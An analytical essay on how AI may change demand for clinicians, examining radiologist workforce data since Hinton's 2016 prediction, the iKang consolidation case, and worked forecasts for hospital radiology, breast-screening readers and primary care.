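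If AI carries out the consultation itself, people can use more care while clinicians have less work. Clinicians lose the visits that AI replaces and gain the patients it refers to them, so their work grows only if AI refers a larger share than it replaces. Suppose AI handles 1,000 consultations and refers 28 per cent of patients to a doctor, the share of cases that Utah's prescription-renewal system passed on. At the 12 per cent substitution rate from the study of respiratory illness, doctors lose 120 visits and gain 280. At the 83 per cent rate from the Medicare study, they lose 830 and gain 280. First consultations may lead to more or fewer referrals than renewals do, but the substitution rate matters more to doctors' jobs than the total number of consultations.

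Neither the 461 online visits in which AI questioned patients first nor the first phase of Utah's renewal pilot can show whether patients would use more care. A doctor still handled every case in both, so the limit on clinicians' time remained.

The trial of autonomous eye screening in Bangladesh removed that limit for some patients, and the clinic's visits per specialist hour rose by 40 per cent. Telehealth produced no comparable increase in American clinics. But the trial took place at one hospital with a long queue and measured eye examinations, not general consultations. Utah's pilots could provide a test closer to ordinary medicine once doctors review only a sample of cases. The state would need to record how many patients would otherwise have seen a clinician and how many the AI refers to one.

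## Radiology: the forecast tested against ten years of data

American hospitals employ more radiologists than they did in 2016, when Hinton made his prediction. They also pay them more and struggle to find them, so the prediction was wrong in its original form. This is weaker evidence about how AI can affect clinical jobs, because the number of radiologists also depends on how many the country trains and how many scans doctors order.

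### How many radiologists there are

Published estimates of growth in the number of radiologists differ mostly because they cover different years and different people. The highest, 17 per cent, comes from the Harvey L. Neiman Health Policy Institute, which was founded by the radiologists' professional association, the American College of Radiology. The institute counted 30,723 radiologists enrolled to treat Medicare patients in 2014 and 36,024 in 2023 (Imaging Technology News, 2024). This growth would include radiologists who had already worked for years before enrolling. The total also depends on how radiologists are defined, since *Projected US Radiologist Supply, 2025 to 2055* gives 37,482 for 2023 from the same kind of Medicare data.

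A Yale study found that the number of radiologists grew 12 per cent, from 34,328 in 2010 to 38,306 in 2022, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions*. Half of that period came before Hinton made his forecast. The number of radiologists per 100,000 people rose only from 11.1 to 11.5.

The number of US radiologists rose from 34,817 in 2017 to 37,831 in 2024. These totals come from adding up three groups that the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) lists separately, using AAMC (2018) for 2017 and the AAMC figures in Becker's *How 1 million active US physicians break down across 52 specialties* for 2024. The main radiology category fell by 2.4 per cent between 2016 and 2021, according to Becker's Hospital Review, but it excludes neuroradiologists, whose numbers rose by 41 per cent between 2017 and 2024, and interventional radiologists,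 whose numbers rose by 18 per cent.

| Who is counted | Period | Growth | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAMC, main radiology category only | 2016–2024 | 3% | 0.3% |
| Yale study, practising radiologists | 2010–2022 | 12% | 0.9% |
| AAMC, with the two subspecialties | 2017–2024 | 9% | 1.2% |
| Neiman Institute, enrolled in Medicare | 2014–2023 | 17% | 1.8% |

The AAMC's three groups combined are the best guide, because they cover the years since Hinton's prediction and don't depend on Medicare enrolment. Growth of 1.2 per cent a year comes to about 13 per cent over a decade, close to the 10 per cent that the economist Christoph Herpfer gave Quiroz-Gutierrez.

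Only the AAMC's main radiology category has figures from both before and after 2016. It contained 27,570 doctors in the AAMC's 2014 data book, according to Becker's ASC Review, 27,852 in 2016 and 28,618 in 2024. It grew by 0.3 to 0.5 per cent a year before 2016 and 0.3 per cent a year afterwards. The earlier period is too short to prove much, but growth did not visibly change after AI arrived.

### Why the number could hardly have fallen

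Training takes so long that the workforce would have kept growing for years even if every student had taken Hinton's advice. The country had 1,090 training places in 2010. According to the ACR, the share of radiologists leaving the profession each year rose from 1.1 per cent in 2014 to 2.5 per cent in 2022. If about 1,100 people joined each year and 1.8 per cent of 33,000 left, the workforce would have grown by about 500 a year. That is 4,500 over nine years, compared with a rise of 5,300 in the Neiman Institute's count.

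That calculation includes neither AI nor demand for scans. As long as hospitals hire everyone who finishes training, the headcount mostly reflects decisions made five or more years earlier about training places.

Training places also help to explain why the number of radiologists has grown more slowly than the number of doctors overall. The number of American doctors rose by 16 per cent between 2017 and 2024. If radiologists had kept pace, there would have been about 2,400 more of them in 2024. The number of radiology trainees rose by only 23 per cent between 2010 and 2024, so a forecaster might mistake a gap partly caused by limited training for displacement. Trainees in all specialties rose by 35 per cent in ten years, according to the AAMC's *U.S. Physician Workforce Data Dashboard 2026 Key Findings* (2026), although part of that rise may come from osteopathic programmes being added to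 the count.

A falling headcount wouldn't have proved Hinton right either. The number of pediatric radiologists fell from 2,190 in 2016 to 2,032 in 2023, and the ACR discusses the decline as a problem of doctors leaving, not of automation.

### Pay and vacancies

A drop in demand for radiologists would probably have shown up first as lower pay. Their average pay was about $350,000 in the survey of doctors that the medical website Medscape published in 2011, according to Radiology Business' *Radiology rises to the No. 3 highest paid specialty, surpassing cardiology*. It was about the same in 2015, judging by the increase that Gans quotes. By 2025 it had reached $571,000, a rise of 63 per cent, or roughly a fifth after inflation.

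The latest increase, 9 per cent in one year, comes from a sample of about 177 radiologists (Radiology Business, *Radiologists earning an average of $571,000, up 9% year over year*), so it could easily be a few points off. But Allegretto's *Doximity* (2025), which draws on a much larger survey of doctors, also reports that radiologists' pay rose faster than average in 2024, by 7.5 per cent compared with 3.7 per cent across the health care workforce. The rise since 2015 is good evidence that demand for radiologists' time grew faster than the supply. High pay alone would be weak evidence, since radiology was already the best-paid specialty in Medscape's 2012 survey.

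Job advertisements also suggest a shortage, but they exaggerate it. The recruiting site RadBoard listed 7,469 open radiology jobs in May 2026, equal to about a fifth of the workforce. Recruiters and hospitals may advertise the same post, and some advertisements are for temporary cover. The 1,470 jobs open for more than 60 days, equal to about 4 per cent of the workforce, are a more cautious measure. In a 2023 survey reported in Radiology Business' *‘Understaffing is ubiquitous’ in radiology*, 69 per cent of radiologists said their organisation was short of staff.

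### What the record can rule out

Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that radiology caseloads rose by 25 per cent between 2018 and early 2025. If this figure covers all scans, and the number of radiologists grew by 8 per cent, the average radiologist was reading about 16 per cent more scans in early 2025 than in 2018.

AI probably accounts for little of that. Issue Number One, a news site at the City University of New York's journalism school, says that about 30 per cent of American radiologists used AI in their routine work in 2025, but it gives no source, so the figure is rough. If each of them saved 7 per cent of the working day, as radiologists at the better of the two Beijing hospitals may have done, the national saving would be about 2 per cent. That is equivalent to 800 radiologists, less than a year's intake of trainees. Even this may be too high. Andrew Moriarity, who runs a large radiology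 practice in Michigan, told Issue Number One that AI adds to the work because doctors have to check its output.

The formula therefore predicts that the country needed about 22 per cent more radiologists in 2025 than in 2018 (1.25 × 0.98), but it had 8 per cent more. The forecast would have been a growing shortage, rising pay and heavier workloads, which is roughly what happened.

But a forecaster who expected AI to save 10 per cent of hours would also have predicted a shortage, because the need for radiologists would still have grown by about 13 per cent (1.25 × 0.9), more than the supply. For 8 per cent more radiologists to read 25 per cent more scans without working harder, AI would have had to save almost 14 per cent of hours. Rising pay and resignations suggest that the saving was well below that. The record is therefore strong evidence against a large saving by 2025, but it can't distinguish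 a saving of 5 per cent from none.

### Other reasons for the growth in scans

Several causes other than AI contributed to the extra scans in those years, but people who cite radiology as proof that AI creates work often assume that AI caused the increase.

Most of the 25 per cent growth in scans came from doctors scanning patients of the same age more often, not from the ageing population, which is the usual explanation. Older people have scans at least twice as often as everyone else, but the share of Americans aged 65 or over rose only from about 16 to 18 per cent between 2018 and 2025. This raises scans per person by less than 2 per cent if older people have twice as many scans as younger people, and by about 3 per cent if they have three times as many. The population also grew by about 4 per cent, so ageing and population growth together explain 6 or 7 of the 25 points.

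Wider insurance coverage explains even less, because most of the gain under the Affordable Care Act of 2010 came before 2017.

Doctors' ordering habits are a more likely explanation. The ACR reports that one large medical centre's emergency department increased its use of CT angiography, a scan of the blood vessels, for headache or dizziness by 67 per cent in five years. At the start of that period, 71 of 422 scans found something abnormal, and that share then fell. Eric Christensen, the Neiman Institute's research director, told Issue Number One that an emergency doctor without time for a full examination finds it easier to order a scan. The doctor also avoids the risk of a lawsuit over a missed diagnosis, and the radiologist gets the extra work.

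AI probably caused little of the increase in demand, because most radiologists still weren't using it in 2025. Scanning also grew quickly after hospitals replaced film with digital images, long before this software existed. AI may still have added some demand by making scans quicker and results faster, as Quiroz-Gutierrez suggests.

### The missing comparison

To separate AI's effect from these causes, researchers would need to compare similar practices with and without it. They could track radiologists' hours per thousand scans, vacancies and pay at practices that had the same mix of scans in 2018, some of which bought AI in 2019 and others in 2024. Mergers make this difficult. The number of American practices with radiologists fell from 5,059 in 2014 to 4,313 in 2023. Larger practices probably buy AI sooner and may also find it easier to recruit, so some of AI's apparent benefit in a simple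 comparison would be due to size.

The American lung-clot study and the Beijing study provide only partial evidence, because neither measured radiologists' total hours or hiring. AuntMinnie's *AI tools may not meet breast radiologists' expectations in practice* reports a survey that compared breast radiologists who use AI with those who don't. Among non-users, 59 per cent expected AI to reduce recalls and 56 per cent expected it to reduce burnout, but only 35 and 29 per cent of users, respectively, reported these benefits. The survey compares opinions, and the two groups may work in different kinds of practice, but the gap is a reason to discount forecasts from people who haven't yet used the software.

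In 2025, 75 per cent of British radiology departments used AI to identify features on scans, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *More work than relief*. A department counts even if only a few of its doctors use AI, so this figure isn't comparable with the American 30 per cent. Britain was still 2,300 radiologists short. Drafting reports was the use that most often reduced workload, but only 24 per cent of departments said it did. Widespread adoption of software that points out findings doesn't seem to be enough to end a shortage.

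### A company that cut its radiologists by 60 per cent

The clearest case of AI replacing radiologists is iKang, a Chinese health-check company that sells mostly to employers and has more than 150 branches in 54 cities. *AI Didn’t Replace the Radiologist. It Replaced the Junior One* (Gong, Li and Liu, 2026) describes how iKang went from 400 radiologists to 160 while still reading about 8 million images a year.

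Each iKang branch used to have two or three radiologists, who read its scans separately. In 2021 the company began testing AI that reads each scan first and marks suspicious areas, and by 2025 every branch was using it. A radiologist still looks at the whole scan and makes the final decision. The company estimates that reading time fell by about half. It then moved most of the reading to 16 regional centres. A specialist in Xi'an, for example, now reads scans from Yinchuan and Hohhot.

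Each radiologist now reads 50,000 images a year, 2.5 times the earlier 20,000. Halving the reading time would by itself cut 400 radiologists to 200, so the further drop to 160 needs a different explanation.

Pooling the work could account for most of the difference. Suppose ten branches average 60 scans a day each, but each keeps enough staff to read 75 on busy days, or 750 in total. One branch's busy day often coincides with another's quiet one, so a single centre might need staff for only about 620. That is 17 per cent fewer, compared with the 20 per cent cut from 200 radiologists to 160.

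The company also chose which radiologists to keep by ability, error rate and seniority, and paid bonuses for extra reading. Those who stayed may have been faster than average to begin with, and may now work harder or longer. If so, some of the apparent time saving came from the selection and the bonuses.

Even the halving of reading time may not be entirely due to AI. Assuming 250 working days a year, each radiologist used to read 80 images a day and now reads 200. The founder of Rad AI told Quiroz-Gutierrez that he read 150 to 200 studies per night shift before founding the company. His cases were different, and an image may not be the same as a study, but the comparison suggests that iKang's branch radiologists had time to spare. The company could have pooled some of their work by sending scans to another city, which doesn't require AI.

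All these figures come from the company, with no comparison group of branches that kept the old system. Customer complaints fell by about half, but there were few to begin with, and a patient may not learn of a missed tumour for years. Gong and colleagues also don't say what happened to the 240 radiologists who left, and if hospitals hired them, China lost fewer radiology jobs than iKang did.

iKang mostly kept its experienced radiologists, so the cuts fell more heavily on juniors. Wu (2026) argues in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* that people can't safely hand a task to a machine unless they understand it well enough to notice when the machine is wrong. iKang's senior radiologists learned to read scans without help, and the company can hire others who trained elsewhere, but hiring from elsewhere would not work if every employer cut its junior posts.

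### Why iKang and American radiology came out differently

Gong and colleagues contrast iKang with the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group that employs 55 per cent more radiologists than it did a decade ago. The terms of the formula account for most of the difference between iKang and American radiology as a whole.

| Term | iKang | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Task coverage (*c*) | Reading images is almost the whole job | Reading takes a third to a half of the day |
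| Handover share (*a*) | AI reads every scan first | About 30% of radiologists use AI |
| Time saving (*r*) | About half of reading time, by the company's estimate | Little measured saving |
| Outside growth (*D*) | About 1 | Up to 1.25 between 2018 and 2025 |
| Unmet demand | No sign of any | Most radiologists say they are short of staff |

The most important difference is that faster reading doesn't bring iKang more work, because employers pay for a yearly check of each employee. To keep all 400 radiologists busy at the new rate, the company would have needed 20 million images a year instead of 8 million. With no growth in demand and a saving of 0.5, the formula gives 200 radiologists. That is much closer to the real result than a forecast based on American radiology would have been, but it is 40 too high because the formula leaves out pooling.

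The kind of work matters almost as much. Most scans at a health check are of people without symptoms, and a chief physician, not the radiologist, writes the final report. The reading was easy to move elsewhere because it was only weakly tied to other tasks. An American hospital radiologist who spends the afternoon on procedures and phone calls with surgeons would be harder to move to a regional centre.

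The change was also easier because iKang owns all its branches and put AI into them with one decision, while thousands of American practices each decide for themselves. The company pays for a patient's first specialist consultation after a suspicious finding, so it bears the cost of false alarms as well as keeping the savings.

Legal barriers were lower in China, but local rules still required some branches to keep a radiologist on site. An American company that moved its reading to regional centres would need radiologists licensed in every state where it scanned patients. American law would not clearly forbid the rest of iKang's system. Medicare and Medicaid require a licensed doctor to make the final reading, and at iKang a radiologist still does. That requirement doesn't prevent one doctor from reading 2.5 times as many scans.

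### Is radiology a guide to other jobs?

People who expect AI to leave most jobs intact now often cite radiology. GRASP Lab's *This job has become the ultimate case study* (2026) reports that technology executives used the example at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, and that a White House paper on AI and the economy used it too. Executives who sell AI have a commercial interest in the example, but the economists who use it have better reasons.

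Gans compares radiologists to the canary that miners took underground to detect gas. Radiologists' work seemed unusually suited to AI, so if even they are doing well, other workers should be more confident. A decline in radiology would have been harder to interpret, because it might have had many causes. Herpfer adds that people in complex jobs spend any time they save on their remaining tasks, so a job disappears only when AI can do all of it. The official American projection is that radiology jobs will grow by 5 per cent between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3 per cent for all occupations.

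The canary argument works only if radiologists have been exposed to the kind of AI that Hinton had in mind. They have had little exposure so far, since perhaps 30 per cent use AI, and mostly software that looks for one finding at a time. A forecaster might start with a 50 per cent chance that AI will eventually replace most radiologists. If it will, the number of radiologists was still perhaps 90 per cent likely to grow by 2026, because adoption is slow. If it won't, growth was perhaps 98 per cent likely. Seeing the growth therefore lowers the chance of eventual replacement only from 50 to 48 per cent.

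Radiology may also be a poor guide to some other jobs because licensing, payment rules and malpractice insurance help to keep radiologists employed. Translators and customer service agents have no such protection, so radiologists' success is weak evidence about their prospects. It is better evidence for other doctors, and to a lesser extent nurses, because they also have licences and insurers pay for much of their work by the visit. But they may not have the same shortage or a workload that grows by a quarter in seven years.

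One objection to Herpfer is that a job can shrink long before AI does all of it. Radiologists at iKang still read every scan, but 60 per cent of the posts are gone. Herpfer's claim that people fill their saved time with other tasks holds where those tasks exist and somebody will pay for them, as in a busy hospital. In the GRASP Lab article, Po-Hao Chen, a radiologist at the Cleveland Clinic, describes a different risk, that hospitals will use AI to let a family doctor or nurse do work that now needs a specialist. Radiologists could then lose work to other people even if AI never worked alone.

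Some of the evidence in this debate is about imaging technicians, not radiologists. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, contrasts Hinton's prediction with a shortage of 600 imaging technicians in the San Francisco Bay Area. Technicians operate the scanners, but Hinton was talking about the doctors who read the results. If AI made reading scans cheaper and doctors ordered more of them, hospitals would need more technicians even while they needed fewer radiologists.

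Herpfer's comparison with accountants has the same problem. When spreadsheets took over routine calculation in the 1990s, accountants moved into advisory work and their profession survived, but the United States lost a great many bookkeeping clerks, who had done much of that calculation. Counting only accountants leaves out these clerks, just as counting only iKang's senior radiologists would leave out the juniors.

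## Three forecasts worked through with numbers

Each forecast below starts with 100 full-time clinicians in 2026 and estimates how many the same service would need in 2031 and 2036. The low and high values of each input mark the range that the evidence allows, and where nobody has measured an input, the value is a judgement. The formula is the same as in the clinic example:

*m* = *c* × *a* × *r*

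jobs after ÷ jobs before = *D* × (1 − *m*) × (1 − φλ*m*)^(−ε)

### Hospital radiologists

| Input | 2031: low / central / high | 2036: low / central / high | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task coverage (*c*) | 0.04 / 0.30 / 0.53 | 0.20 / 0.45 / 0.53 | Vancouver time study; AI's reach is a judgement |
| Handover share (*a*) | 0.30 / 0.60 / 0.90 | 0.50 / 0.80 / 0.95 | About 30% of American radiologists use AI now |
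| Time saving (*r*) | 0 / 0.25 / 0.50 | 0.10 / 0.35 / 0.70 | Two Beijing hospitals and iKang |
| Labour share (λ) | 0.1 / 0.2 / 0.5 | 0.1 / 0.2 / 0.5 | Judgement |
| Pass-through (φ) | 0 / 0.25 / 1 | 0 / 0.5 / 1 | Insurers take years to lower fees |
| Elasticity (ε) | 0.1 / 0.2 / 0.5 | 0.1 / 0.2 / 0.5 | Range of most studies |
| Outside growth (*D*) | 1.03 / 1.10 / 1.17 | 1.06 / 1.22 / 1.38 | Population forecasts and recent growth in scans |

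Excluding breaks, radiologists in the Vancouver study spent 39 per cent of their time reading images and 14 per cent setting protocols, so AI that did both tasks entirely would cover 0.53 of the job. The central value assumes that AI can handle three quarters of the reading by 2031, and all of the reading plus half of the protocols by 2036.

The low time saving for 2031 is zero because one of the Beijing hospitals saved no time in its first year. The saving could be negative. In Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists* (2026), the radiologist Andrew Moriarity compares medical AI with early self-driving cars, which needed twice as many people as an ordinary car. The high time saving for 2036 is 70 per cent, which assumes that AI clears 40 per cent of scans alone and halves the time spent on the rest (0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7).

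In the central case, the radiologist's time is about 20% of the price of a scan, because the price also covers the scanner and the technician.

Outside growth is the hardest input to choose. In *Projected US Imaging Utilization, 2025 to 2055*, Christensen, Drake and colleagues (2025) estimate that imaging use will be 17 to 27 per cent higher in 2055 than in 2023, a rise of 0.5 to 0.7 per cent a year, if people of each age and insurance type keep having scans at the current rate. The high value is 3 per cent a year, because American caseloads recently grew at about that rate. Radiology Business' *Radiologist shortage will persist into 2055 without counteraction* reports that CT use would rise by 45 per cent instead of 25 if recent trends lasted until 2030. The central value is 2 per cent a year.

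The central forecast for 2031 is:

*m* = 0.30 × 0.60 × 0.25 = 0.045

1.10 × 0.955 × (1 − 0.25 × 0.2 × 0.045)^(−0.2) = 1.05

And for 2036:

*m* = 0.45 × 0.80 × 0.35 = 0.126

1.22 × 0.874 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.126)^(−0.2) = 1.07

Hospitals would therefore need 105 radiologists in 2031 and 107 in 2036. Without AI they would need 110 and 122, so AI would reduce the need by 5 posts in 2031 and 15 in 2036.

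Those 15 posts might have stayed empty anyway. Radiology Business reports that the number of radiologists will grow from 37,482 in 2023 to 47,119 in 2055 if the number of training places doesn't rise. At that rate, the 100 radiologists of 2026 become about 107 by 2036, so hospitals could not hire 122. There may also be a backlog. Federal planners expect the supply of radiologists to meet 90 per cent of demand in 2038, according to *The physician shortage by specialty in 2038* from Becker's Physician Leadership. If the gap is already that large, the 2026 workload would occupy 111 radiologists, and hospitals would need 119 in 2036 even with AI, so all 107 would have jobs with or without the software.

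### Readers in a screening programme

The next forecast covers radiologists' reading time in a European breast-screening programme where two readers assess each mammogram. The programme decides whom to invite, so the number of mammograms hardly changes. The forecast counts full-time reading posts, though many readers also do other work.

| Input | 2031: low / central / high | 2036: low / central / high | Basis |
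|---|---|---|---|
| Task coverage (*c*) | 0.90 / 0.95 / 1.00 | 0.90 / 0.95 / 1.00 | Judgement: AI can't assess a few poor images |
| Handover share (*a*) | 0 / 0.30 / 0.45 | 0.30 / 0.45 / 0.90 | Swedish trial; speed of adoption is a judgement |
| Time saving (*r*) | 0.7 / 0.9 / 1.0 | 0.7 / 0.9 / 1.0 | Judgement: single readers may take longer |
| Labour share (λ) | 0.3 / 0.5 / 0.7 | 0.3 / 0.5 / 0.7 | No effect, because φ is zero |
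| Pass-through (φ) | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | Women pay nothing |
| Elasticity (ε) | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | Women come by invitation |
| Outside growth (*D*) | 0.98 / 1.00 / 1.02 | 0.95 / 1.00 / 1.05 | Fixed volume, with small population changes |

In the Swedish MASAI trial, AI took over 45 per cent of readings. If a programme let AI clear the mammograms that the trial sent to a single reader, two radiologists would read only the other 10 per cent, and *a* would be 0.9. The central value for 2031 is below the trial's 0.45 because England's large trial runs for about three years, and a national rollout would come after that.

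By 2031, *m* is 0.95 × 0.30 × 0.9 = 0.26, so the programme needs 74 readers for every 100 it has now. By 2036, *m* is 0.95 × 0.45 × 0.9 = 0.38, and it needs 62. Since *D* is one, the losses relative to a world without AI are the same, 26 posts per 100 and then 38. The saving for 2036 is within the range of 31 to 44 per cent that screening programmes and trials have reported.

The forecast may be too high for a programme that also merges its reading centres, just as the formula's estimate was too high for the Chinese company iKang.

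### Primary care where AI can treat simple cases

The last forecast is for a state that lets AI renew prescriptions and treat simple complaints without a clinician's approval in each case, as Utah's pilots are designed to allow in their later phases. Of the 100 clinicians, 50 are doctors and 50 are nurse practitioners.

| Input | 2031: low / central / high | 2036: low / central / high | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
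| Task coverage (*c*) | 0.15 / 0.35 / 0.50 | 0.25 / 0.45 / 0.65 | Veterans' clinics for notes; the rest is a judgement |
| Handover share (*a*) | 0.20 / 0.40 / 0.70 | 0.40 / 0.70 / 0.90 | Utah's AI recommended 72% of renewals |
| Time saving (*r*) | −0.10 / 0.40 / 0.65 | −0.10 / 0.50 / 0.65 | AI scribes and telehealth substitution |
| Labour share (λ) | 0.3 / 0.5 / 0.6 | 0.3 / 0.5 / 0.6 | Medicare's fee for an office visit |
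| Pass-through (φ) | 0 / 0.25 / 1 | 0 / 0.5 / 1 | Insurers take years to lower fees |
| Elasticity (ε) | 0.1 / 0.25 / 0.5 | 0.1 / 0.25 / 0.5 | Ellis and colleagues, visits to non-specialists |
| Outside growth (*D*) | 1.02 / 1.05 / 1.10 | 1.05 / 1.10 / 1.20 | Judgement: 1% a year from ageing and population |

Writing notes between visits took 14 per cent of a session in the veterans' clinics. The forecast assumes that renewals and simple complaints take another quarter of clinicians' time. These two shares overlap a little, so *c* is 0.35. A clinic could replace the assumed quarter with a count from its own appointment records. By 2036 AI might also manage some routine blood pressure and cholesterol treatment.

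As in the telehealth comparison, the time saving depends on the share *s* of AI consultations that replace a visit. If the AI refers 28 per cent of its patients to a clinician, the saving per visit replaced is:

*r* = (*s* − 0.28) ÷ *s*

At the 83 per cent substitution rate from the Medicare telehealth study, *r* is 0.66. At 28 per cent it is zero, and below that clinicians end up with more work. AI scribes save about 18 per cent of the time spent on notes, so the central value of *r* for 2031 is between zero and 0.66.

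By 2031, *m* is 0.35 × 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.056, and the clinics need 99 clinicians, compared with 105 without AI. By 2036, *m* is 0.45 × 0.70 × 0.50 = 0.16, and they need 94, compared with 110.

Patients may already be going without care, however, and the sources disagree about how many. Trilliant Health's *As the Number of Residency Positions Increase in 2026* (2026) projects that the supply of primary care doctors will meet 80 per cent of demand in 2038. If today's clinicians also do only 80 per cent of the work patients want, there is work for 125 clinicians for every 100 now employed. Becker's Physician Leadership's *Could the primary care workforce finally see relief?* reports a projected gap of 151 million visits in 2030. At half an hour a visit and 1,600 hours a year, that is work for about 47,000 more clinicians, or roughly 13 per cent of a workforce of 375,000. A preliminary 2024 model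 from the Association of American Medical Colleges suggested that nurse practitioners and physician assistants could meet all demand for primary care within a decade.

The supply of clinicians also limits how many can be employed. Becker's Physician Leadership reports projected growth of 2.8 per cent a year for nurse practitioners in primary care and about 0.2 per cent for family and internal medicine doctors. At those rates, the 100 clinicians would become 117 by 2036.

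| Care that patients want in 2026, in clinicians' work | Jobs in 2036 without AI | Jobs in 2036 with AI | Displaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (no shortage) | 110 | 94 | 16 |
| 113 | 117 | 105 | 12 |
| 125 | 117 | 117 | 0 |

In the forecast with the largest shortage, AI eliminates no jobs and patients get the care they were missing. Nearly the same software leaves 23 trained clinicians without work when there is no shortage, including 7 who would have had none anyway. A state legislature considering letting AI treat patients should therefore measure its own state's backlog before relying on a national figure.

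### Which input decides the result

The next table varies one input at a time and holds the others at their central values for 2036. Each cell gives the number of clinicians needed at that input's low value, then at its high value, before any allowance for shortages.

| Input changed | Radiologists | Screening readers | Primary care |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 107 | 62 | 94 |
| Task coverage (*c*) | 115 to 104 | 64 to 60 | 101 to 86 |
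| Handover share (*a*) | 113 to 104 | 74 to 23 | 101 to 89 |
| Time saving (*r*) | 118 to 92 | 70 to 57 | 113 to 89 |
| Labour share (λ) | 107 to 107 | 62 to 62 | 93 to 94 |
| Pass-through (φ) | 107 to 107 | 62 to 62 | 93 to 95 |
| Elasticity (ε) | 107 to 107 | 62 to 62 | 93 to 95 |
| Outside growth (*D*) | 93 to 121 | 58 to 65 | 89 to 102 |
| *No AI* | *122* | *100* | *110* |

Price elasticity, the main point of dispute in arguments about the Jevons paradox, changes the radiology forecast by less than one job in 100. The effect is small because the radiologist's time is a small part of the price, the saving is modest, and only half of it is passed on to the patient.

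Whether the number of radiologists rises or falls depends on outside growth in demand for scans and on how much time AI saves. At the central estimate of time saved, headcount falls if demand grows by less than about 1.3 per cent a year. At the central estimate of growth, it falls if AI saves more than half of the time on the work handed over, as iKang claims to have achieved.

No single input brings the screening programme back to 100 readers, which would take 63 per cent more mammograms. The number of posts that remain depends mostly on the handover share, which depends on whether the programme still requires a radiologist to look at every image.

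In primary care, several inputs can push headcount above 100, but only the time saving can make AI add more work than it removes. If only a quarter of AI consultations replaced a visit, the clinics would need 113 clinicians, 3 more than without AI.

Several inputs could also be wrong in the same direction. If coverage, handover, time saving and outside growth all took the values worst for employment, the 2036 figures would be 69 radiologists, 10 screening readers and 67 primary care clinicians. With the values best for employment, they would be 137, 85 and 121.

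### If AI does nearly all the cognitive work

The central forecasts assume that clinicians still sign or check much of what AI does. A forecaster should also work out what happens if Emanuel and co-authors are right that AI will do cognitive work better alone. Suppose that by 2036 AI covers almost everything except physical work, the law no longer requires a clinician's signature, and *a* and *r* are both 0.9.

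| | Coverage (*c*) | Hours saved (*m*) | Needed in 2036 | Needed without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 0.85 | 0.69 | 39 | 122 |
| Screening readers | 1.00 | 0.81 | 19 | 100 |
| Primary care clinicians | 0.80 | 0.65 | 40 | 110 |

Radiologists would keep procedures, which take 12 per cent of their working time, and some conversations with patients and surgeons. Primary care clinicians would keep physical examinations, vaccinations and the patients who insist on seeing a person. The share of work each group would keep is a judgement.

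Cheaper care would not save many of the other jobs. If insurers and patients received the whole saving and the elasticity were 0.5, the highest in the range, employers would need 41 radiologists and 47 primary care clinicians. Keeping all 100 in each field would require an elasticity of about 6.5 in radiology and 2.4 in primary care. A large backlog wouldn't help much either. If patients wanted 25 per cent more primary care than they get now, the clinics would still need only 51 clinicians.

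Retirement could absorb only part of the fall. If hospitals hired nobody for ten years and radiologists kept leaving at the ACR's figure of 2.5 per cent a year, 78 of the 100 would remain, twice as many as the work would require. The rest of the adjustment would have to come from shorter hours, lower pay, changes of specialty or dismissals.

The formula may overstate the losses in this case because it leaves out new kinds of service. Even so, including the case lowers the average forecast. If a forecaster gives it a one in four chance and the central radiology forecast three in four, the expected number of radiologists needed is 90 (0.75 × 107 + 0.25 × 39), even though the most likely result is growth.

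### Official projections

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics published new projections in August 2026. The figures for doctors come from its *Physicians and Surgeons*, and those for nurse practitioners come from its *Fastest growing occupations*.

| Occupation | Jobs in 2025 | Projected jobs in 2035 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 28,700 | 29,600 | 3% |
| Family medicine doctors | 114,300 | 118,000 | 3% |
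| General internal medicine doctors | 73,100 | 76,000 | 4% |
| All doctors | 862,800 | 894,100 | 4% |
| Nurse practitioners | 336,300 | 474,100 | 41% |

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' radiology figure and the central forecast of 107 both show slow growth, but their agreement is weak support for either. The Bureau's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* explains that the method assumes technology will progress about as fast as in the past, and that staff adjust for new technology only where the evidence for a change is convincing. Most of the adjustments for AI affect computing, the arts, business administration and law. The Bureau's health projections therefore assume little or no acceleration in AI, and the three worked forecasts differ mainly by including it.

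The widest gap is in primary care. A 41 per cent rise in the number of nurse practitioners, many of whom work in other specialties, is hard to reconcile with a need for 94 primary care clinicians for every 100 working now. Both can be right if shortages are large or few states let AI treat patients alone. If neither is true, many new nurse practitioners will graduate into a shrinking job market. The Bureau of Labor Statistics advises readers to rely on the direction and relative size of its projections more than on the exact numbers (*Employment Projections*, 2026).

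### Wachter's forecast

The same release projects that office and administrative support jobs across the economy will fall by 4 per cent, or 752,100, by 2035, partly because of AI, while jobs for health care practitioners and technical staff will grow by 8 per cent. These projections are close to Wachter's forecast that AI will eliminate hundreds of thousands of health care jobs but few clinical ones. American health care employs nearly 20 million people, so 400,000 lost jobs would be about 2 per cent of the total.

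His clearest example is from his own hospital system, UCSF Health. About 100 of its busiest clinicians once had a human scribe, and now thousands of its doctors use an AI scribe at a fraction of the cost. Recent layoffs also fit his forecast, though they don't show that AI is the cause. In June 2026, the hospital group UPMC announced it would lay off 200 people, mainly in non-clinical roles, and cut 300 open positions (Halleman, 2026, *UPMC to lay off 200 employees, cut 300 open positions*).

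Wachter expects clinicians to keep their jobs for two kinds of reason, which will not last equally long. The first is scarcity. Most of the markets he knows have so few specialists that a fall of 10 to 20 per cent in consultations would only ease the shortage, and the central radiology forecast is consistent with this. The second is legal and institutional. Courts in malpractice cases look for a responsible doctor, billing requires a clinician, unions will resist, and California law fixes the number of patients per hospital nurse. Legislators and insurers can change all of these. His forecast is convincing for ten years of assistive AI, but it is of little use for a decade in which a clinician's signature is no longer required.

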